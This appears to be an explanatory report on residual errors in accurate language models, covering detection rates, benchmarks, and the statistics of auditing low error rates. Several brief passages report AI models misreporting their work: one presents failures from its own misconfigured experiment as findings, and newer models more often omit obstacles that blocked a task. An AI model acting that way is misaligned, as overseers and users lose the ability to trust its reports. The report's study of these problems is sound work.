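# Residual errors in accurate language models: how they are checked for, missed and passed on

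## What residual errors are and how they are counted

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers, summaries, code and whole documents on request. Early models made mistakes so often that careful users expected them. Current ones are right most of the time on many everyday tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the announcement of one of the models behind ChatGPT, reports that 93.9% of the model's answers to a sample of real users' queries had no detected error when it could search the web. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the accompanying technical document, reports a factual error rate below 1% in five subject areas, including finance and tax.

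A residual error is an error that remains in the output of a model that is right most of the time on that kind of task. The definition specifies the kind of task because a model's accuracy can vary from one task to another. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on document work in regulated finance. They scored 100% when they copied set fields out of a fund's terms, but about 80% when they reconciled a closing balance against a log of transactions, so no single accuracy figure describes both tasks.

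Residual errors are hard to catch because they are rare and appear in well-written text, such as a wrong number in a fluent sentence. A lower error rate may make checking less work and the final result more reliable, but part of that gain may be lost if people and machines check poorly for rare errors.

### A brief with nine figures

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on what it means for AI to save time, presents a thought experiment about a one-page brief that gives revenue, net income and operating margin for three listed companies. The figures are copied or worked out from the companies' quarterly filings, and the brief takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst compares a model's draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. A second analyst gets the same draft, thinks it looks good and finishes in six minutes, so the brief goes out with both wrong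 figures in it.

The error rate, q, is the probability that an output is wrong before anyone checks it. The detection probability, d, is the probability that a check catches an error that is present. An error counts as caught only if it is also repaired. In a later experiment with AI reviewers, for example, Lijo counted a wrong figure as caught only if the reviewer changed it to the true one. An escaped error is one still present when somebody uses the output, and the rate of escaped errors is q(1 − d).

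Nobody can measure q or d without ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the model under test. The filings supply it for the brief. Elsewhere it is easier to get wrong than it seems. One case in Ahuja's study asked how to classify a client under European investment rules, and the answer key marked the client as passing size tests that its figures failed. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check on the study passed, and Ahuja found the fault only by noticing an implausible result. A checker cannot supply its own ground truth either, because its count leaves out the errors it misses. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found that an error rate computed through an AI checker stayed near 3% while the true rate reached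 32%.

A model can decline to answer, so its error rate q can be lower than one minus its accuracy. OpenAI compared two of its older models on short factual questions. The first answered 22% of them correctly and the second 24%, but the first declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second almost never declined and got 75% wrong.

### Three senses of auditability

Auditability is how feasible it is to check a system's work. It covers three jobs, one of which is checking a single output. This is easy for the brief, because a reader can open the filings and make nine comparisons.

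Another approach is to estimate the error rate over many outputs. Someone has to draw a sample of briefs, check every figure in each and count the wrong ones. When errors are rare, most of that work finds nothing. Lijo collected 140 briefs from a small, cheap model and found no errors except those planted on purpose. This is good news about the model, but it helps very little in deciding whether the model errs once in a thousand briefs or once in ten thousand.

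The remaining job is to trace an error to its source. For example, if a client calls about an odd operating margin, someone would need to establish that the model divided the wrong line by revenue, which page that line came from, and which later documents copied the result.

An accurate system can still give reviewers little help in finding its remaining errors. When Ahuja's models summarised real fund filings, 96.4% of the scored statements were correct, and 93.1% of the passages the models quoted appeared in the filing. But the confidence the models stated for each item scored only 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A reviewer could therefore trace most statements to the filing but had no useful guide to which ones to check first.

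### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a research desk produces 1,000 briefs a year, and count a brief as wrong if any figure in it is wrong.

| Error rate (q) | Detection probability (d) | Wrong drafts | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

If checking catches the same share of errors as before, a model that makes a tenth as many errors leaves a tenth as many in the briefs. If d, the share caught, falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the model improves, escaped errors fall only from 1% to 0.9%, and the desk's clients would hardly notice the improvement.

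The desk would notice a large improvement, because it sees only the errors it catches, and those fall from 90 a year to one. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI-assisted submissions, Naito (2026) argues that an institution's feedback responds to the errors it observes. In this case, the desk's record would show a ninetyfold improvement when the real improvement was a tenth.

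The steep drop in d is an illustration, and experiments would have to show whether anything like it happens. Escaped errors rise when the share of errors missed, 1 − d, grows by a larger factor than q shrinks. In the table, the missed share grows ninefold and q shrinks tenfold, so slightly fewer errors escape. Even with no checking at all, the escape rate could not have risen, because it cannot exceed q, which is now 1%, the same as the old escape rate. The more carefully a desk checked under the old model, the more its escape rate can rise under the new one. A desk that began with d at 0.99 let one wrong brief through in 1,000 under the old model, and at a d of 0.1 it lets nine through under the new one.

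d can fall partly because of how people check. Psychologists describe automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely when it usually works, and the low-prevalence effect, in which searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. d is also an average over different kinds of error, so it can fall even when the checker works as hard as before. Lijo planted several kinds of error in the briefs and limited how many lines an AI reviewer could look up. The reviewer corrected 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, an error that leaves the same number on the page twice. It corrected between 44% and 67% of the other kinds, such as a figure from an earlier period or two swapped digits. If a model stopped making the first kind of error but kept making the others, d would fall even if the reviewer did not change.

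### Per claim or per document

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts individual claims or whole reports. If a model is right on 99.5% of claims and its errors are independent, a report with 40 claims has about an 82% chance (0.995^40) of being free of errors, so nearly one report in five contains at least one. For the brief with nine figures, the chance is about 96%. For 99% of the 40-claim reports to be free of errors, the model could be wrong on only about one claim in 4,000.

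Real errors are not independent of each other. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5, provides a rough test. It reports that 12.7% of the older o3 model's claims were wrong and that its answers averaged nearly nine claims. If errors were independent, about 70% of answers would contain at least one, but the chart reports major errors in 22% of answers. Some of the gap exists because the 22% counts only major errors, and some probably exists because errors cluster, with a few bad answers containing many of the wrong claims. Assuming independence therefore probably overstates how many documents are affected and understates how bad the affected ones are.

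The choice of unit also changes how large an improvement looks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 in 2026, it reported that individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and full responses 18% less likely to contain any error. The test used prompts on which users had complained of factual mistakes, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts are much higher than in ordinary use. The improvement for full responses can be smaller because an answer with three mistakes still counts as wrong after the model stops making one of them. Longer answers can also reduce it. According to the newsletter karozieminski, which summarised OpenAI's figures for the next model, GPT-5.5, single claims were right about 23% more often, but answers were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake, because the model included more facts in each answer.

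### The last percentage point

Gains in accuracy have diminishing returns on a leaderboard that ranks models by their percentage score on a test. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, even though both steps remove nine in ten of the remaining errors.

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% removes 90 wrong briefs in every 1,000, and raising it to 99.9% removes nine more, so a leaderboard correctly shows the second gain as smaller. But for someone who relies on the briefs, each step makes the average gap between errors ten times longer. An analyst who handles ten briefs a week meets a wrong one about every ten weeks at 99% accuracy and about every two years at 99.9%, which is long enough to forget that errors happen.

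High scores can hide differences of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested small models on many variants of the same school arithmetic problems, taking a majority vote over repeated answers. On one set of variants, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed on 0.025% of problems and the other on 0.061%, about 2.4 times as often. Over a million queries, 99.9% accuracy means 1,000 failures and 99.999% means ten. A company that runs the model inside a payments system will notice that difference, though someone who sends a dozen queries a day is unlikely to.

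### More output, more errors

The number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the volume of work, so errors can increase while the rate falls if the volume grows enough. In Naito's example, AI-assisted development triples the applications a review agency receives and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. On the research desk, 1,000 briefs at a 1% error rate contain ten wrong ones, and 3,000 briefs at 0.5% contain fifteen.

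Those are errors before checking. If the same reviewers work the same hours, they can read only a third of the larger number of briefs as carefully as before, and d across all the briefs falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The number of wrong briefs that get past review then rises from one to ten or eleven, even though the model is twice as accurate.

There is some evidence that people produce more documents when they use language models. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 24% and 89%, depending on field and background. Patent applications in Japan in December 2025 were 2.7 times the previous month's figure. Neither number is a yearly growth rate, and the link between the Japanese surge and AI drafting comes from the trade press. One could also fairly reply that three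 times as many briefs means three times as much work done, and that a client who reads one brief cares about the error rate. The total number of errors matters more where every error affects someone, as in drug approval or patent examination, which are the settings Naito has in mind.

### Two expectations

People commonly expect better models to need less checking and give cleaner results. The best argument for this is that the number of escaped errors can't exceed the number the model makes. If a model gets one brief in 1,000 wrong and nobody checks its work, one bad brief in 1,000 gets through. If a model gets one in ten wrong and a checker catches nine errors in ten, ten in 1,000 get through. When q is low enough, changes in d hardly matter. OpenAI sells its models on roughly these grounds. When it announced GPT-5.2, it promised professionals fewer mistakes and a more dependable tool,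 though it also told them to double-check anything critical. By September 2026, it was telling users of GPT-6 Astra that they could delegate tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgment.

The opposing view is that as errors become rarer, they become harder to find and spread further. The errors that remain in a good model's output are the ones that look right. A checker who has found nothing wrong in two hundred briefs reads the next one less carefully. Colleagues also copy from the briefs without checking the filings, because the briefs are nearly always right. One wrong margin then ends up in a valuation and later in a slide, and the error may compound over many steps. Naito argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise for similar reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a legal analysis, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) call a version of this the "accuracy paradox", in which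 greater accuracy can create false certainty and blind trust, and so weaken the checks that used to catch mistakes. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measured the effect.

The disagreement is over how fast d falls as q falls, and how many later documents each escaped error gets into. If d stays reasonably high and few people reuse the output unchecked, the optimists are right. If the share of errors missed grows about as fast as q shrinks, a better model saves time for the desk but leaves its clients with about as many wrong figures as before.

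## Benchmark measurements of how errors change as models improve

Most of what anyone knows about the error rate q comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. Benchmarks also show which kinds of error disappear as models improve and which kinds remain, and the detection probability d depends on which kinds remain. They don't measure d itself, because no user is there to catch the mistakes.

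### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy, whereas most new benchmarks are harder than the ones they replace. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

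Researchers at Google started Humanity's First Exam from blunders by leading models that people had shared widely on social media. They sorted about 500 trial questions into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, in tests run in May and June 2026. The question also had to be solvable with common sense, and a failure had to look absurd in a model that can do far harder things. The final set, released on November 24, 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains one of the questions they kept and three variations on its wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

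The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

Part of that drop comes from the larger unit, as with claims and reports, because a model that is right 97% of the time on every question will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to someone who runs the same job every week. The five models also scored 100% when any success in several attempts counted, which suggests that they can do these tasks but fail at them intermittently. An auditor therefore learns little from trying a question once and getting the right answer.

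Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. This suggests that analysts should check a number more carefully when a model read it off a chart than when it copied it from text.

These percentages are presumably higher than the error rate on ordinary easy questions, because each family was built from a question that some model had already failed. The filter also relied on models from spring 2026, so it could miss mistakes that only newer models make.

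### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

An accuracy score doesn't show where the errors are. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes measuring the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 got every product right for numbers up to 126 but failed on 127 × 82, so its horizon was 126. On other tasks, the first failure came at much smaller sizes.

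| Task | Horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two whole numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Tell whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s | 4 digits | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Tell whether brackets balance | 10 brackets | A string of 11 | No | Yes |
| Find the fewest colours that keep joined points different | 4 points | 5 points, 4 lines | 2 | 3 |

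The third failure is especially strange because an odd number of brackets can never balance. Sato tested the model without tools, and a model that uses a calculator may have no horizon for multiplication. But the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 on the ChatGPT website also often failed to judge a short string of brackets. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times since, and its successors may not fail on the same items.

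Sato's results for Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, show how errors change with model size. Sato tested seven models on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The smallest got 4,412 wrong and the largest 141. The errors that remained in the larger models looked closer to right. The share of errors that differed from the right answer by an exact multiple of ten, up to 100, was 58% for the smallest model and 90% for the largest. People make the same mistake when they forget to carry in long multiplication, and GPT-5.2 made it on 127 × 82, where its answer was off by exactly 100.

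Checking only the last digit of these products would have missed at least 58% of the smallest model's errors and at least 90% of the largest's, so d would have fallen as the model improved. But the number of errors that got past the check would still have dropped from at least 2,569 to at most 141. This case clearly supports the optimists, because q fell about thirtyfold and the share of errors missed could not have doubled.

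The horizon can be an unstable measure. A single error on a small problem can cut it from 100 to 9, and one Qwen model's horizon varied between 26 and 43 depending on how the prompt was worded. But it can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. The two largest Qwen models both scored 98.6%, with horizons of 33 and 42. The measure is hard to use more widely mainly because it requires testing every problem of a given size, which is possible for multiplication but impractical for briefs about companies.

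### Errors that repeat

A checker without an answer key can run the model again and compare the results. If two drafts of a brief give different operating margins, at least one of them is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the errors that this method can't reveal.

They first took a model's answer to a question with randomness switched off, then drew 15 more with some randomness switched on. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if the other 15 all meant the same thing as it did, and an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

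They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, using trivia and science questions. The largest had about 70 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes but repeated a larger share of them every time.

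In a hypothetical example, a research desk has a model draft every brief twice and checks the filings whenever the drafts disagree. With the old model, 100 of 1,000 briefs are wrong, and the second draft differs in 70 of those cases. With the new model, only 40 are wrong, but the second draft differs in 10. The error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but d falls from 0.7 to 0.25, so 30 wrong briefs go out with either model.

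Tan and colleagues also measured how well existing methods detect each kind of error. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One method, semantic entropy, groups repeated answers by meaning and uses wide variation as a sign of possible error. Across four models, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

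That collapse follows almost directly from the definition. If every answer agrees, the method can't flag an error, and it rates a right answer that varies a little as more likely to be wrong than a wrong answer that never varies. Methods that don't use resampling also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more telling. When a model judged whether its own answer was true, the scores were 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Scores fell less for classifiers that read the model's internal activity, but they still fell.

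A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used a different model to process the answer, and this improved detection of self-consistent errors in every setting they tried. However, stronger models' errors may be harder for any verifier to catch.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the models of late 2026, because the study used much weaker models, short factual questions and a single setting for randomness. Its authors leave the cause of these errors open but suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. The best models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam seem to come and go between attempts, unlike these errors. This is probably because a model repeats a fact it has learned wrongly, while its slips in counting or reading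 a picture vary from one attempt to the next. If so, running a model twice is a reasonable way to find slips but a poor way to find wrongly learned facts.

### Guessing and declining

Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when they lack the answer to a question. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance.

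Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that a model answered wrongly on half the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were false.

In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. Together these figures imply roughly the following:

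| Model (October 2026) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon but was also wrong nearly four times as often. Opus is the better model if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Above that level, Carbon is better. Carbon's output is also easier to audit, because users can see which questions it refused and look those up, while a wrong guess looks like any other answer.

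These differences depend more on how readily a model guesses than on how many facts it has learned. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the guessing to the usual way of grading. If wrong answers are not penalized, a model scores best by attempting every question, so laboratories benefit from training models to guess. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the newer model had learned more facts.

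The fall from 88% to 4% in about a year suggests that a developer can change this behaviour quickly. The comparison is rough, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% shows that the change doesn't come automatically with a more capable model. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much. A model that refused every question would score zero, and in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

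### Whole pieces of work

Errors in longer tasks are more varied, and they are currently not rare. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

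Epoch published a further round on November 17. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Every number in such a write-up can be accurate, so a reader would have to check the experiment's set-up to see that the conclusion is unfounded.

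Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Residual errors in the strict sense start to matter once a model is good enough for people to stop doing the job themselves.

Other tests of long tasks give similar results, and their scores depend heavily on whether they count requirements met or whole tasks completed without error. On a set of 200 professional assignments by Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 56.6%. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) points out that this is the weighted share of the harder requirements that the model met, not the share of projects it finished without error. On another test, the earlier Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model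 but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

Errors can also occur outside the result that the user sees. ShellBench tests agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and bills. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that about 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, which a check of the result alone would miss. In one task involving records of a laptop handover, agents failed to spot and conceal a confidential access token in 18.6% of attempts.

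OpenAI reported a related problem in its own models when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. It said they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make these omissions much less common.

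When a model doesn't report a problem it ran into, its work is harder to audit because the reader loses the best clue to where an error might be. Suppose a model collecting nine revenue figures can't open one company's filing and takes that figure from a news article. Unless it says so, the analyst doesn't know which figure to check first and has to check all nine or trust them all. The problem is worse when the output has no figure to compare, as when a model searches a folder of contracts for a certain clause, skips a file it can't read and reports that it found nothing. The report looks complete, and only someone who knows what was in the folder could tell that it isn't.

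### Whether anyone would notice

Humanity's First Exam can't show what share of models' remaining errors a user would easily spot, because its questions were chosen for being easy for people. On other material, people also struggle with the problems that models get wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation. People scored 84.6% on the problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7%, about what they would get by guessing, on those that at least three quarters got wrong. This is indirect evidence, since the people answered the problems themselves and never reviewed a model's answer, but a reviewer who relied on intuition would probably have missed many of those errors.

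Partly right answers are another difficulty. *The Shared Word* (2026) studied Dutch word puzzles in which one answer has to fit several clues. The wrong answers of two strong models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, usually still fit one or two of the clues, as did the best human player's. Someone who found that an answer fit the first clue might well stop checking and miss the error.

Experienced users can also use a model extensively without encountering the errors. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review by a writer who had used the model extensively before its launch, concludes that its weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is compatible with an error rate of a few per cent on questions chosen to cause errors, because one person's ordinary work may contain very few such questions.

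Benchmarks are of little use for estimating how much harm an error would do. Most count a misspelt name and a missed payment equally, and the few that weight errors have to choose the weights. In Artificial Analysis's overall score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may suit a quiz but is far too lenient for a drug dose. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, is stricter. A submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on its main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A law firm might agree with that rule and still not know how much an invented citation would harm it.

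Tests can make models look worse or better than they are in real use. Some make models look worse because they don't allow the web search or calculator that a user would have, or because their creators removed everything the models could already do. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 faulty reference answers among 99 physics questions from a well-known expert exam. Other tests make models look better. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the need to grade answers mechanically favours clear-cut tasks over the messy ones found in real work, and Epoch's hand-graded results fit that argument.

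These biases don't cancel predictably, so a published score can't be used as the error rate for a particular desk's briefs. The desk would have to check a sample of its own briefs, and the better the model, the larger the sample has to be.

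## Statistical limits on showing that an error rate is low

An auditor who checks a random sample of a good model's outputs often finds no errors. This result is stronger evidence of a low error rate when the sample is larger.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets a share q of briefs wrong and an auditor checks n of them. If errors are independent, all n briefs are right with probability (1 − q)^n. When q is 1% and n is 100, that probability is 37%, so a clean audit would not be surprising.

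If a model's error rate is q, an audit of n independent outputs finds no errors with probability (1 − q)^n. By convention, an auditor who finds no errors rules out any q for which this probability is at most 5%. Setting (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q). For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/q. An audit of n outputs that finds no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

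| Claim about the error rate | Clean audits needed | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

A desk that produces 1,000 briefs a year would need three years of error-free output to support a claim that its error rate is below 0.1%, and 30 years to support 0.01%. It would change models many times before then, and a clean record for an old model is only indirect evidence about a new one. The 140 briefs in which Lijo found no errors except the planted ones rule out rates above about 2.1%. In Lijo's own example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and it takes 352 clean drafts to confirm that a model is below that rate.

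Here too, the limit depends on whether the unit is a figure or a brief. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the rule to single fields in financial documents and also finds that a limit of 0.1% requires about 2,995 of them. At nine figures a brief, 333 briefs would supply that many figures, but they would support only a weaker limit, 0.9%, on the share of briefs that contain an error. If errors cluster in a few briefs, nine figures from one brief are weaker evidence than nine from different briefs, so 333 briefs may be too few even for the claim about figures.

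Better statistical methods can't reduce these numbers much. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which studies automatic checkers of written-out reasoning, notes that the exact binomial test behind the rule is the most powerful non-randomized test for a fixed sample. The paper compares the test with two more complex methods in 21 settings, and neither does better in any of them.

### Audits that find an error

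The numbers in the table assume a perfect result and leave almost no margin for chance failures. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests systems on very long inputs, and a system passes an input only if it reads some 43,700 events without a mistake. With 299 passes out of 299, the lower confidence bound on the success rate is 99.003%. A single failure lowers it to 98.4%, and a tester who wants to allow for one failure and still claim 99% needs 473 inputs.

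A good model can easily fail such an audit. A model that gets 0.5% of briefs wrong meets the 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 random briefs right. For a model that gets 0.1% wrong, the chance is 74%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives the general formula and finds that the chance of passing falls sharply as the true rate approaches the limit. The rule of three therefore gives only the minimum number of checks, and an auditor who wants a good chance of certifying a model slightly better than the standard needs to plan many more.

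How strongly a clean audit favors a lower error rate over a higher one depends on the rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to provoke harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for factual errors. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. An auditor who wants to know whether a new model has halved an error rate of 0.1% therefore learns almost nothing from 520 clean results. In such cases, Kaur advises looking for tests on which a good and a bad model would behave very differently, because a few of those can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts.

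### What engineers found about critical software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, at far lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

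Butler and Finelli concluded that testing alone can't establish that software fails less than once in ten million hours. On a desk that finishes a brief every two hours, an error rate of 1% means an average of one wrong brief every 200 hours. They would class that as low reliability, so their infeasibility result doesn't apply to it. For most uses of language models, auditing is expensive but possible.

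Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. A tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect a 50% chance that the program will run for as long again without failing. On this view, after 1,000 briefs without an error, there is a 50% chance of an error in the next 1,000. The tester needs other evidence to be confident of a much longer run without failure. In one of their examples, someone who will test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe, before testing, that the program can achieve this.

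A developer's good record provides a little of that other evidence. If ten products in a row have met a standard and the tester had no view beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will meet it. They also found diminishing returns in finding and fixing faults. In data from one command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Something similar probably happens when AI developers train away the mistakes users report most often.

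Both papers also reject running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the combined system is less reliable than the multiplication implies.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had taken their earlier argument to set a fixed numerical limit, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the procedure that marks each output right or wrong could be trusted. Language models are in much the same position. A laboratory can generate a million answers overnight, but unless a program can mark them, as it can with arithmetic, someone has to check which ones are right.

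### The verification tax

The rule of three concerns how often a model is wrong. Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that checking whether a model's confidence is accurate becomes harder as models improve. Wang's ε is the error rate, the same quantity as q.

A model is well calibrated if it is right on 99% of the answers to which it assigns 99% confidence, on 80% of those to which it assigns 80%, and so on. The calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, ignoring the gap's direction. If a model is two percentage points overconfident on half its answers and two points underconfident on the other half, its calibration error is two points, even though the gaps would average to zero if direction were counted.

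Because gaps between confidence and accuracy count in either direction, the auditor can't simply pool all the answers. The standard method sorts m labelled answers into B groups by confidence and measures the gap in each group. Using few groups lets opposite gaps cancel within a group, but using many leaves so few answers in each that chance alone produces gaps. Wang assumes that the gap changes by at most L points for each point of confidence. The error from grouping is then at most about L/B, and the error from chance is about √(qB/m). The best choice of B makes the two equal, which leaves a total error of about (Lq/m)^(1/3). Wang also proves that no method can improve on this worst-case error by more than a logarithmic factor, provided the model's confidence is concentrated near its actual accuracy.

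The error in a calibration estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels. An auditor therefore needs eight times as many labels to halve it, compared with four times as many when estimating an ordinary error rate.

Wang also asks when an auditor can detect that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model claims 99.9% confidence on every answer, and the auditor wants to know whether its error rate is 0.1% or 0.2%. In 500 answers, the auditor expects half an error at the lower rate and one error at the higher, and will often see none in either case. No method can reliably distinguish the two rates when the expected number of errors, mq for m audited answers and an error rate of q, is below about 1, but detection becomes possible well above that. The rule of three has the same form, since an auditor would expect three errors in 3/q audits.

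### Are better models harder to audit?

Wang summarises the result as "better models are harder to audit". Whether this is true depends on the precision the auditor wants. The figures below assume 10,000 labelled answers and L = 1, and the margin on the error rate is two standard errors. The calibration column leaves out the formula's unknown constant, so only the column's trend is reliable.

| Error rate (q) | Margin on the error rate | As a share of q | Error in the calibration estimate | As a share of q |
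|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 points | 6% | 2.2 points | 22% |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 20% | 1.0 point | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 points | 63% | 0.46 points | 464% |

As a model improves, estimates of its accuracy and calibration become more precise in percentage points but less precise relative to its error rate. The relative precision is much worse for calibration than for accuracy.

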